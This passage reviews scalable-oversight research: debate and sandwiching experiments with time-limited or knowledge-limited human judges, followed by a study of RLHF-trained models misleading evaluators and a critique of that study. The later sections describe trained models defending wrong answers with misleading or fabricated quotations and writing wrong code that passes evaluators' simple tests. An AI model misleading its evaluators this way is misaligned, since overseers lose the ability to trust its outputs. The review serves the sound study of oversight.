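The pilot is therefore decent evidence that another 30 or 60 seconds would not have made the arguments useful, but it is little evidence of what judges could achieve with much more time. If the exponential speed-accuracy curve were fitted to these results, it would level off at around 70%. Untimed readers do much better than that on QuALITY's HARD questions, even though they have to choose among four answers. Accuracy must therefore rise again with more time, probably because judges have two ways of finding evidence. Searching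 for keywords yields most of its benefit within a minute or so, while reading the story takes about a quarter of an hour.

A flat curve also doesn't show why the judges missed what they did. It would look the same if they could not find the passage in two minutes, found it but reasoned badly, or stopped as soon as one answer seemed plausible. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may still have been short enough to make people rush as much as they did at 60, though they would then have expected the effect to vary more between judges. In the main study, judges who took longer on average were not more accurate, but they chose their own pace, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a limit.

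### Five minutes per judgment

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) followed up with *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, which added a round of counter-arguments and lengthened the time limit. They reused the stories, questions and arguments from the single-turn study and hired new writers to produce the counter-arguments. This time they based the limit on how long people needed.

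The researchers ran a pilot with 32 judges from the freelancing site Upwork, chosen from 144 applicants. They first answered without a time limit and without the story, using only snippets or snippets and arguments. They answered again after seeing the replies, and a third time after up to five minutes with the story. The researchers kept the 16 judges who had been most accurate at the end. The table gives their times.

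| Stage of the pilot | Median time | Middle half of the times |
|---|---|---|
| Opening snippets, with or without arguments | 73 s | 49–101 s |
| Replies | 56 s | 35–82 s |
| Story | 117 s | 54–195 s |

In the main experiment, the story was available from the start, so judges had to fit the opening material and the story into one judgment. The researchers added the upper-quartile times for those two stages, 101 and 195 seconds, and rounded the total, 296 seconds, to five minutes. Judges who are slow with the arguments are not always slow with the story, so probably fewer than a quarter of the judgments needed longer. Five minutes is still only enough to read about a third of a typical story.

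In the 90-second study, the median judge spent 57 seconds on the snippets, arguments and story together. The Upwork judges in the pilot, with no clock running, spent 73 seconds on the opening material alone. The two groups differed in skill and pay, but the comparison suggests that a short limit can make people hurry even if they never reach it, because they plan for it from the start.

In the main experiment, each judge answered twice, with up to five minutes each time. The first judgment came after the opening snippets, with or without arguments, and the second came after the replies. Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only if a judge was less than 60% sure. The researchers raised this threshold to 75% when judges were more confident than expected. The results for the first judgment follow.

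| Abstaining pays below | Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| 60% | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| 75% | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| 75% | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

Judges had more than three times as long as before, but they again did no better with arguments than with the quotations alone. The small differences were not statistically significant, and adding counter-arguments did not change this.

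Rewarding abstention shows which errors the judges suspected. With snippets only, abstentions rose by 15 points. Correct answers fell by 11.5 points and wrong ones by only 3.4, so most of the additional abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. Judges who run out of time or fail to find the right passage often know they are guessing, which gives them a good reason to abstain. The 13.7% of answers that were still wrong are more likely to come from judges who thought they had found the evidence, though some may come from judges who don't like to abstain. After the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they did not want to seem indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer.

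The second judgment gave the same person more time on the same question. Under the 60% threshold, accuracy with snippets stayed at 74.8%. Under the 75% threshold, it rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, abstentions fell by the same amount, and the share of wrong answers did not change. Judges who had the arguments showed the same pattern. The second judgment seems to have helped people who knew they were unsure but not those who were confidently wrong. This is only suggestive, because the difference between the two judgments was not significant and judges also received new material between them.

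The two studies differ in more than their time limits, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of raising the limit from 90 seconds to five minutes. With snippets, judges in the 90-second study were right on 72% to 74% of the questions. The five-minute judges were right 74.8% of the time if abstentions count as errors, 78.8% if they count as half right, and 81.4% if they are excluded. The five-minute judges therefore did about 1 to 9 points better, depending on the scoring. But they were the better half of a group of hand-picked freelancers, and they had different bonuses and a different way of answering. Any of these differences might explain the improvement. Isolating the effect of time would require randomly assigning the same kind of judges to the two limits.

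Some of the remaining errors may come from the questions rather than the judges. Parrish and colleagues reread a sample of the debates and found that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers were defensible to some extent. More time does not help judges with such questions.

### Hiding the story instead

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) removed both the time limit and the judge's access to the story. The judge read only what the debaters wrote and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters after each round and decided when to stop. The debaters were people with access to the story, most of them experienced competitive debaters from New York University.

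If debates could go on forever, the debaters could quote the entire story. At up to 500 characters of quotation per round, this would take about 55 rounds for a typical text. To represent the limited time and attention of a real supervisor, the researchers made each additional round cost the judge a little of her score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer scores −0.25. If she is 90% sure of the wrong answer, she scores −3.42. The penalty for continuing is small by comparison, so a well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect to gain from another round if it makes her two percentage points surer. Judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored, so the scores determined only their place on a leaderboard. Because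 they were paid by the hour, they lost no money by taking their time, unlike the Mechanical Turk workers.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates, compared with 74% of the time in consultancy, where the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the correct answer half of the time and for the wrong one otherwise. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and the debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate (78%) had no advantage over consultancy (80%).

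Limiting time and hiding the text both keep the judge from reading the story, but they have different effects. In the example of the lease, a judge with 90 seconds can still open page 8, and with ten more minutes she will. If the lease is hidden, she learns what "initial term" means only if someone quotes the definition, however long she thinks about the other quotations. Hiding the text creates an artificial knowledge gap that only the debaters can fill. On the speed-accuracy curve, a deadline stops the judge partway along, while hiding the text lowers the asymptote. Before the debates began, that asymptote was close to guessing, as the judge's initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

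Michael and colleagues argue that their design better models supervising a system that knows far more than its supervisor. They also suspect that judges in the earlier studies paid little attention to the arguments because they could skim the story themselves and learned little more from the arguments. They describe both earlier studies as giving the judge 90 seconds, but the two-turn study allowed five minutes per judgment, so haste is a less convincing explanation for its result. A time limit, however, more naturally models a supervisor who could check everything but is too busy. Neither design models a system that reasons better than its judge from the same information.

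Debate's success here is consistent with its earlier failure because the comparisons were different. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, whereas the earlier studies compared it with quotations for both answers and no arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made a comparison similar to the earlier one, with the story hidden from the judge. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was more accurate with the debaters' quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the side that was wrong. A language model is not a person, but the result suggests that the arguments in the earlier studies would have added little even without a time limit.

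### Judges who stop too early

Some judges still decided hastily when they had no time limit. Michael and colleagues examined every human debate that the judge got wrong. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in another 8%, immediately after changing her mind. In this third of the mistakes, the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning behind her decision. The researchers had expected judges to have enough incentive to continue despite the small penalty. They suggest that the effort of judging another round also discouraged judges from continuing, and propose requiring one more round after the opening statements or after a change of mind.

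Judges got only about 24 debates wrong, so the 33% in which they stopped early is about eight debates. To tell whether stopping early causes errors, we would also need to know how often judges stopped just as early and were right. If a third of the correct judgments came equally early, an additional round might change little.

In 38% of the mistakes, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. The researchers call this inattentiveness, but it could also include shallow reasoning. The argument was on the judge's screen and she could read it for as long as she wanted, so a time limit cannot explain these mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes, some of which also fall in the first category, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

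Khan and colleagues fixed the length of each debate at three rounds, partly to prevent judges from stopping too soon. The debaters were language models, and transcripts were limited to 900 words, which take about four minutes to read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Even though judges could not stop early, inattentiveness contributed to 25% of their errors in debates. Poor use of evidence by the debater with the correct answer, who failed to show judges the right passage, contributed to 67%.

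A more recent experiment with human judges had no stated time limit but required a minimum effort. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges saw arguments from GPT-4o but not the underlying sources. Sessions had three rounds and took about 11 minutes on average. Judges had to write at least 50 characters of feedback in each round, and the researchers discarded abnormally short sessions.

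Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 60.0% after a consultancy. Some of this difference may be because the debate judges read the arguments more carefully. All 68 participants did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, giving priority to those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges had also already practised the task. They did not know much more at the outset, since 63.2% of judgments were correct before the debates and 61.4% before the consultancies.

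## Sandwiching with a five-minute limit and with no limit

In a sandwiching experiment, participants try to get reliable answers from a model that is better at the task than they are. Experts who are better than the model then check the result. The name comes from the model's ability being between that of the two groups.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the method in 2021, with medical advice as an example. A language model like GPT-3 has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. Sandwiching tests whether people without medical training can get such a model to give only good advice, without consulting doctors or medical books. For instance, they might accept only the answers that the model repeats however they phrase the question. Once the participants are satisfied with the advice, doctors check it. If a method passes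 many tests like this, researchers have some reason to trust it with a future model that has more medical knowledge than any doctor, and whose advice nobody will be able to check.

In Cotra's examples, the weaker group lacks knowledge or a skill. People who cannot program supervise a model that writes code, or people who barely know French supervise a translator. Researchers can also make participants weaker than a model by giving them too little time. An early sandwiching experiment used one task of each kind.

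### One task with a clock and one without

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chat assistant that had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on human feedback to be helpful.

One of the two tasks was QuALITY, which asks questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question. The story appeared at the top of the chat, but participants were told to skim or spot-check it instead of reading it through. When the time ran out, the software submitted whichever answer they had selected. The other task was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. It had no time limit, but participants could not search the web or use any source other than the assistant.

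Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have made the assistant look less useful. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

The experiment simplified Cotra's proposal by letting participants question the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. People supervising a real system would not get this feedback, so they would have to judge for themselves when a strategy was reliable.

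The results below leave out one participant from each task, for reasons explained later.

| | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Participants with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
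| Experts (published figures) | 93.5% | 90.0% |

The weighted vote combines the four participants' answers and gives more weight to participants who were more confident. The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, rated highest.

On both tasks, participants with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result and much higher than they had alone, but still lower than the experts. The expert figure for QuALITY is more reliable than the one for MMLU, because it is the measured accuracy of untimed readers voting in groups of three, while the MMLU figure is the test creators' estimate of what a committee of specialists would score. If both figures are accurate, the vote with the assistant closed 83% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on QuALITY, and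 half of it on MMLU.

Without the assistant, voting added 9 points on MMLU but only 1 on QuALITY. With the assistant, it added 9 points on QuALITY but less than 3 on MMLU. Voting corrects mistakes that participants don't share. On MMLU's exam questions, people who know different things make different mistakes, but once they all rely on the same assistant, they may all accept the same false claim. On QuALITY, participants could check the assistant against different parts of the story, so they were less likely to all make the same mistake. Bowman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with 100 questions per condition, chance could account for some of the pattern.

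Unaided participants scored surprisingly low on QuALITY, doing no better with five minutes than Pang and colleagues' readers did with 45 seconds (48.2%). Five minutes is enough time to read a third of a story. A person who answers correctly if she has reached the decisive passage, and otherwise guesses among the four options, will be right about half the time, which is no better than a quick keyword search. The two groups are not strictly comparable, however, because the earlier readers had passed a reading test and earned bonuses.

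### The speed-reader and the trivia expert

Bowman and colleagues excluded the best unaided participant from each task. One scored 89% on timed QuALITY, where the other four averaged 49%. Another scored 84% on MMLU, where the others averaged 57%. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that the first was unusually good at speed-reading and the second at trivia. Luck rarely moves a score on 100 questions by more than 10 points, so it cannot explain these results.

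Both excluded participants had beaten the model's best result, so neither was the weaker supervisor that a sandwiching experiment needs. Including them would raise the unaided averages to 56.7% on QuALITY and 62.6% on MMLU. The published results also leave out their scores with the assistant. If the assistant made no difference to them, including them would reduce the average benefit from 28 points to 23 on QuALITY and from 18 to 15 on MMLU. If it misled them, the benefit would shrink further. The assistant would still have helped the average participant unless it misled these two badly, but the published figures describe only people who do poorly without help. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the two makes it harder to observe cases in which the assistant fails to help.

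The cases of the two excluded people also suggest that the time limit caused the others' difficulty. To finish a typical story in five minutes, the speed-reader would have needed to read nearly 800 words a minute, about three times the usual rate. The other participants could have done as well by taking longer, since ordinary readers with no time limit do about as well on QuALITY as the speed-reader did.

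No participant was short of time on MMLU. One question was about which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. A participant who has never heard of the experiment can think for an hour and still have to guess. The speed-reader's speed-accuracy curve had a higher rate β than the others', and the trivia expert's had a higher asymptote λ.

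Some wrong answers on MMLU had causes other than missing knowledge. Some questions need calculation or careful reasoning, and participants may have given up on these too early, although they were paid by the hour and had little reason to hurry. But more time alone would probably not have brought the group near 84%.

### Checking a quotation and checking a fact

On QuALITY, participants mainly used the assistant to find the right part of the story. One participant said the most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then request a quotation that contained the answer. They could then search the story for the quotation to check that it was real. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led to the right place. The strategy worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where the assistant was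 more likely to invent things.

In one conversation, a participant asked what a character, Dennis, had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace. The assistant said the night had let a space pirate escape, but the passage it quoted as proof did not mention this. When the participant asked whether Dennis was ever mugged, the assistant said yes and then described how he caught the pirate. The participant kept asking about the details in each answer option and chose the right one. Anyone with the story on the screen could check a doubtful answer against the text.

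On MMLU, participants had no reference material, so they checked whether the assistant's answers were consistent. They asked for definitions and separate facts before asking the whole question. One participant said this helped to avoid being primed by a false answer. They also turned each option into a true-or-false question and cleared the assistant's memory between options. They learned to trust its facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

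These checks reveal when a model is unsure or reasons badly, but not when it is consistently wrong. The participant who got the Lewin question cleared the assistant's memory and asked about two of the options separately. The assistant said that a democratic leader had produced the most work, and later denied that an authoritarian one had. The participant chose the democratic leader, but the correct answer was the authoritarian one. The assistant had contradicted itself by saying first that laissez-faire leadership had produced the least work and then that authoritarian leadership was the least effective. A more attentive participant might have become suspicious, but would still not have known the answer.

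Participants working alone were underconfident on both tasks, by 11 points on QuALITY and 3 on MMLU. With the assistant, their average confidence was 75% on QuALITY, slightly below their accuracy, and 80% on MMLU, about 5 points above their accuracy. When the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 12% of the time on QuALITY and 19% on MMLU. People without the relevant knowledge seem to have had more trouble telling when the assistant had misled them.

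### How much deference could explain

Success on MMLU may not have required much checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and suggest that participants could have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose each participant either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four options. An unaided accuracy of 57.2% then means that she knows 43% of the answers. If she accepts the model's direct answer on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, her total accuracy is

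0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

This is almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. The calculation probably overestimates how well the strategy would do, because questions that people can't answer are likely to be harder for the model too. Checking may therefore still have contributed to the 75.4%. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, 5 points less than participants achieved. We would expect a difference like this if the story helped them catch the assistant's mistakes, but it is too small to prove that the story did.

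Recchia and colleagues' own evidence comes from conversation length. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The difference was larger in a second dataset from the same researchers, at 3.6 versus 5.8 messages. On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy.

Participants chose how long to continue each conversation, and people naturally ask more about questions they find hard, so the MMLU result doesn't mean that asking more made participants less accurate. Long conversations still didn't make up for what participants didn't know.

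### Seven minutes of questioning and twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In both experiments, its direct answers were right 75% of the time.

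Under these conditions, it is hard to do better than simply consulting the model. The model argued for the answer it considered correct, which researchers call open consultancy, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right 75% of the time. In the debate experiments, a judge who always agreed with the single adviser would have been right only half the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, without access to the web. The instructions allowed more than ten minutes per question and suggested moving on after about fifteen, but participants spent a median of seven. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Some also knew they could earn a bonus if an AI system that imitated their questioning became more accurate.

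Participants answered correctly 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done significantly better by accepting its direct answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit from reading the arguments. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference either.

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of these right. But they also got about 100 of the other 576 cases wrong, so overall they were less accurate than the model's direct answers. They rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, correcting 38% of its mistakes could make up for rejecting at most 12.5% of its correct answers.

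Even some of the 72 successes depended little on the participants' judgment. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or combined information from different replies. Reading arguments for both sides made participants more accurate when the direct answer was wrong, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and reading both sides did not significantly raise overall accuracy.

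Recchia and colleagues suspected that seven minutes might have been too short, and that participants needed sources to check the model against. In their second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and researched it online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check whether its answer was right. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of the two verbs.

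Participants who had the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. In the first group of recruits, participants with the list did slightly worse than those without it. There was no such disadvantage in the second group, who earned $15 for each correct answer and could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, though few did.

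The list probably failed partly because many of its suggestions were unhelpful. Legal, medical and language experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Following the others left participants less time for their own ideas. Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the topics were too specialised for people to learn what they needed in the time allowed.

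Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A person might check three claims in an answer, find that two are true, and trust the conclusion more even though the third is false. But an unbiased person who lacks the necessary knowledge might make the same error if the true claims are easy to look up and the false one is not. Showing the wrong answer to only some participants and comparing their conclusions with those of the others would help to separate the two explanations.

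Ten more people did the same web research without seeing any AI answers, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. At least some people could therefore research these questions successfully, which suggests that the web could partly make up for missing knowledge. The group is too small to show whether seeing GPT-4's answer held people back.

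### Whether a time limit can stand in for a weaker overseer

Time limits are convenient for sandwiching experiments. Researchers can get trustworthy answers to QuALITY questions just by giving ordinary readers more time, whereas a study of missing knowledge needs experts to write or check the questions, as well as participants who don't know the subject. Researchers can also shorten the limit step by step to see how well a method of supervision works as the judge gets weaker. Many real supervisors will also be short of time. If an AI system writes more code in a day than an engineer can read in a month, she may understand every line she reads and still miss an error in the rest.

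Shortage of time and shortage of knowledge are not entirely separate, because a judge with enough time could learn what she needs to know. For a legal question, that might take a law library and months of study, but the two high scorers who worked without AI show that 20 minutes per question is sometimes enough.

A judge who is only short of time can recognise the evidence once she sees it, so a method that finds the right paragraph solves most of her problem. She can check a quotation in a few seconds. The right paragraph may not help a judge who doesn't know what a legal term means, and an explanation from the model gives her another claim to check. Experiments with time limits are therefore likely to make methods that locate evidence look better than they would be for supervising a system whose work people don't understand.

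A time limit can also make a method look worse, because it leaves the judge less time to use it. On QuALITY, where participants had five minutes, conversations with Bowman and colleagues' assistant averaged 6.3 turns, and participants almost never cleared the assistant's memory. On MMLU, where they had no limit, conversations averaged 10.9 turns, and participants cleared the memory twice per question. Participants rarely tested each option separately on QuALITY, perhaps because of the time limit. A supervisor who lacks knowledge but has plenty of time could question the model much more thoroughly.

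Bowman and colleagues' two tasks cannot show how much these differences matter, because the questions and participants also differed. A better test would give the same long contracts to two groups, lawyers with a few minutes and laypeople with several hours. The researchers would adjust the lawyers' time limit until both groups were equally accurate without help, and then give both the same assistant. If the lawyers improved much more than the laypeople, success with time-limited judges would be a poor guide to how well the assistant helps people who lack the relevant knowledge.

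## Evaluators given three or ten minutes to check RLHF-trained models

The sandwiching experiments studied whatever errors the model happened to make, but training can change which errors a judge has to catch. RLHF rewards outputs that a second model, called the reward model, predicts people will rate highly, so it may make errors harder to catch without making them rarer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by giving people three minutes to check an answer about a text or ten minutes to check a program.

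### How the researchers trained and tested the models

For the reading task, the researchers kept only two answers to each QuALITY question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose one of the two and wrote an argument for it. The researchers trained it with two rewards. The task-specific reward imitated the judgments of people in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, who had no time limit. The general reward imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots.

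For the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of coding puzzles with an average of 34 official tests each. A program was correct if it passed all of its tests. In a pilot, evaluators had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest official tests. The evaluators' verdicts after ten-minute checks had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, but only 0.49 with actual correctness. The correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's was 0.63.

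The 35 readers were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and could read the whole passage. The 10 programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering who could write and run tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped those who did poorly, cheated or were careless in practice tasks. The evaluators judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per dataset. They did not know which version had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

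| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false positive rates in the first column cover only questions that both models got wrong, about 100 in each row, so each rate is uncertain by several percentage points. The increases are too large to be mostly due to chance, and they were widespread, with between 71% and 76% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers making more errors after RLHF. The models' outputs were correct hardly more often than before.

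Greater willingness to approve answers would not by itself explain the reading results. About half of the answers were right both before and after training, so if evaluators had simply approved more of everything, their improved accuracy on right answers would have offset much of the loss on wrong ones.

A shortage of time alone also can't explain an error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers, because people who run out of time and guess are wrong half the time. Tempting wrong answers can make them do worse, but Parrish and colleagues' judges still got more than 60% of similar questions right with only the story and 90 seconds. The model's arguments probably drew many readers toward the wrong answer.

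### Evaluators who used all their time

Reduced effort is an unlikely explanation for the increase in misses. Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators tried less hard with the trained model, for example because its outputs looked more professional. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the earlier model's, and wrote slightly more, and more varied, tests for the trained model's. Evaluators earned a fixed amount per judgment, and more if it was correct, so hurrying would have raised their hourly pay if they could go straight on to the next item.

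But the readers' times cannot show whether they needed longer for the trained model. Suppose they would have spent five minutes checking an argument from the earlier model and 12 minutes on one from the trained model if there had been no limit. Under the limit, both times would be recorded as three minutes. Most of Parrish and colleagues' judges finished early, but these readers were still working when the time ran out, so a longer limit is more likely to change their answers.

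The ten-minute limit was also tight for the programmers. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, so if nobody went over the limit, they finished checking at most 14% of those programs within five minutes.

Total time also doesn't show how an evaluator used it. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 750 words in three minutes, or about a fifth of a typical QuALITY text, and some of that time goes to reading the model's argument. A reader could work hard for the whole three minutes and still miss the error because they hadn't read enough of the text, reasoned too shallowly or briefly lost attention.

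Failing to read everything is a less likely reason for missed errors in the programming task, because the programs were short. The program discussed below has 24 lines, which a programmer can read several times in ten minutes.

Confidence ratings may also indicate who would use extra time, because a person who feels certain may stop before a longer limit runs out. After RLHF, readers more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence, while programmers more often did so with 75% confidence. But the readers' pay did not depend on their stated confidence, so they had no financial reason to report it carefully.

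### A wrong program that passed every evaluator's test

One of the puzzles gives the program a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and several ranges of positions, such as positions 2 to 5. For each range, the program must print 1 if someone could rearrange the whole list so that the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 otherwise.

Because any rearrangement is allowed, the original order of the list doesn't matter. The range must have an even length, and the list must contain enough 1s to fill half of it and enough −1s to fill the other half. The trained model's program adds up numbers in their original order without ever counting the 1s and −1s, and it prints 0 for every range that includes the last position.

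The trained model's program passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the official tests. It put the main calculation in a short separate function, where the mistake was easy to see. The trained model used nested loops instead, so evaluators relied on running tests.

Testing the list 1, −1 with a range covering both positions would have exposed the error, because the right output is 1 but the program prints 0. The evaluators evidently did not test a case like this. Three tests drawn at random from the official set would have caught the error about 98% of the time (1 − 0.268³), so the evaluators' tests must have been much easier than the official ones.

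Ten more minutes would have helped the evaluator only if she had used them differently. The program might also have passed another three easy tests, but if she had solved the puzzle herself, she might have realised that the order is irrelevant and seen that the program depends on it. The problem description contained everything she needed, so her mistake looks more like shallow reasoning than a lack of knowledge. An experienced competitive programmer would probably have worked this out faster, perhaps within the original ten minutes.

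The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer separate functions and more branches than the earlier model's. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

This can raise the false positive rate even if evaluators work exactly as before, because fewer of the remaining errors are of the kind their checks detect. Suppose an evaluator rejects a program only when it fails a simple test, and 30 of every 100 wrong programs pass. If training changes another 18 so that they pass the test but are still wrong, she will accept 48 instead of 30, an increase about as large as the one in the programming task.

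Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, which for programs meant passing all the official tests. Evaluators then checked outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Their false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. The evaluators' errors therefore depended on what the reward could detect as well as how long they had to check.

### Real quotations and invented ones

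In the reading task, the trained model often supported wrong answers with quotations. One question asked whether the Belphins in the science fiction story *The Blue Tower* are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but the model argued that they are aliens and quoted the line "We come from beyond the stars". An evaluator wrote that the argument seemed accurate.

The quotation is real. A Belphin says it when a young man asks where his rulers come from, and the narrator calls the Belphins a race in the same scene. Checking it would therefore have made a reader more confident in the wrong answer. In the sandwiching experiment with QuALITY, the participants' most reliable check was finding a quotation in the story, but this works badly when the model has chosen a misleading line.

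With ten more minutes, the evaluator would probably have caught this error, which took no outside knowledge to spot. A reader can cover about 3,250 words in 13 minutes, which is most of a typical text, so she would have had a good chance of reaching the evidence that the Belphins are robots. She might also have found it within three minutes by searching for "robot" or "machine" instead of checking the model's quotation.

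Another question was why a doctor could examine Parks, an alien living on Earth, without becoming suspicious. The correct answer is that Parks's species has almost the same anatomy as humans. The model's answer was that his disguise was too good, and it quoted the doctor calling him a fine specimen of a healthy human being. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator accepted the evidence and wrote that it directly stated how good the disguise was.

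This evaluator didn't need another ten minutes to check the quotation, because searching for it takes a few seconds. She could also have noticed that even a real quotation would not settle the question, because a doctor would say the same about an alien with human anatomy. She plausibly missed this through shallow reasoning, or through inattention if she never compared the quotation with the other answer. Software that marks genuine quotations, like that in Michael and colleagues' debates, would have exposed a fabricated one but would not have helped with the Belphins.

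Lack of knowledge may have contributed to a third miss, on a question about academic publishing. The model argued that journals use "green" open access when they let authors pay to make an article free to read. Making an article free to read in the journal itself is called "gold" open access, while "green" means putting a copy in a repository. An evaluator approved the argument with 75% confidence, but said she would need definitions of the two terms to be certain. If the passage defines them, more reading time would have been enough. Otherwise, she would have needed to know the terms already or look them up.

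Wen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how the trained models misled people, so they do not show how common each cause was.

### A reward that never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the study's code and found that neither model in the reading task had the information it needed during training. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The model that wrote the arguments received only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. In the paper's own runs with the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

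A model that cannot find the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing more convincingly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, used the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying around 50%. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not explain the whole difference from the original result.

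They did not repeat the training with the task-specific reward or for the programming task. In that task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. They suspect the token limit encouraged dense code that is harder to check.

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article either. This reasonably describes some raters, but the evaluators in their own experiment had the story and spent three minutes with it, while the reward model never saw it.

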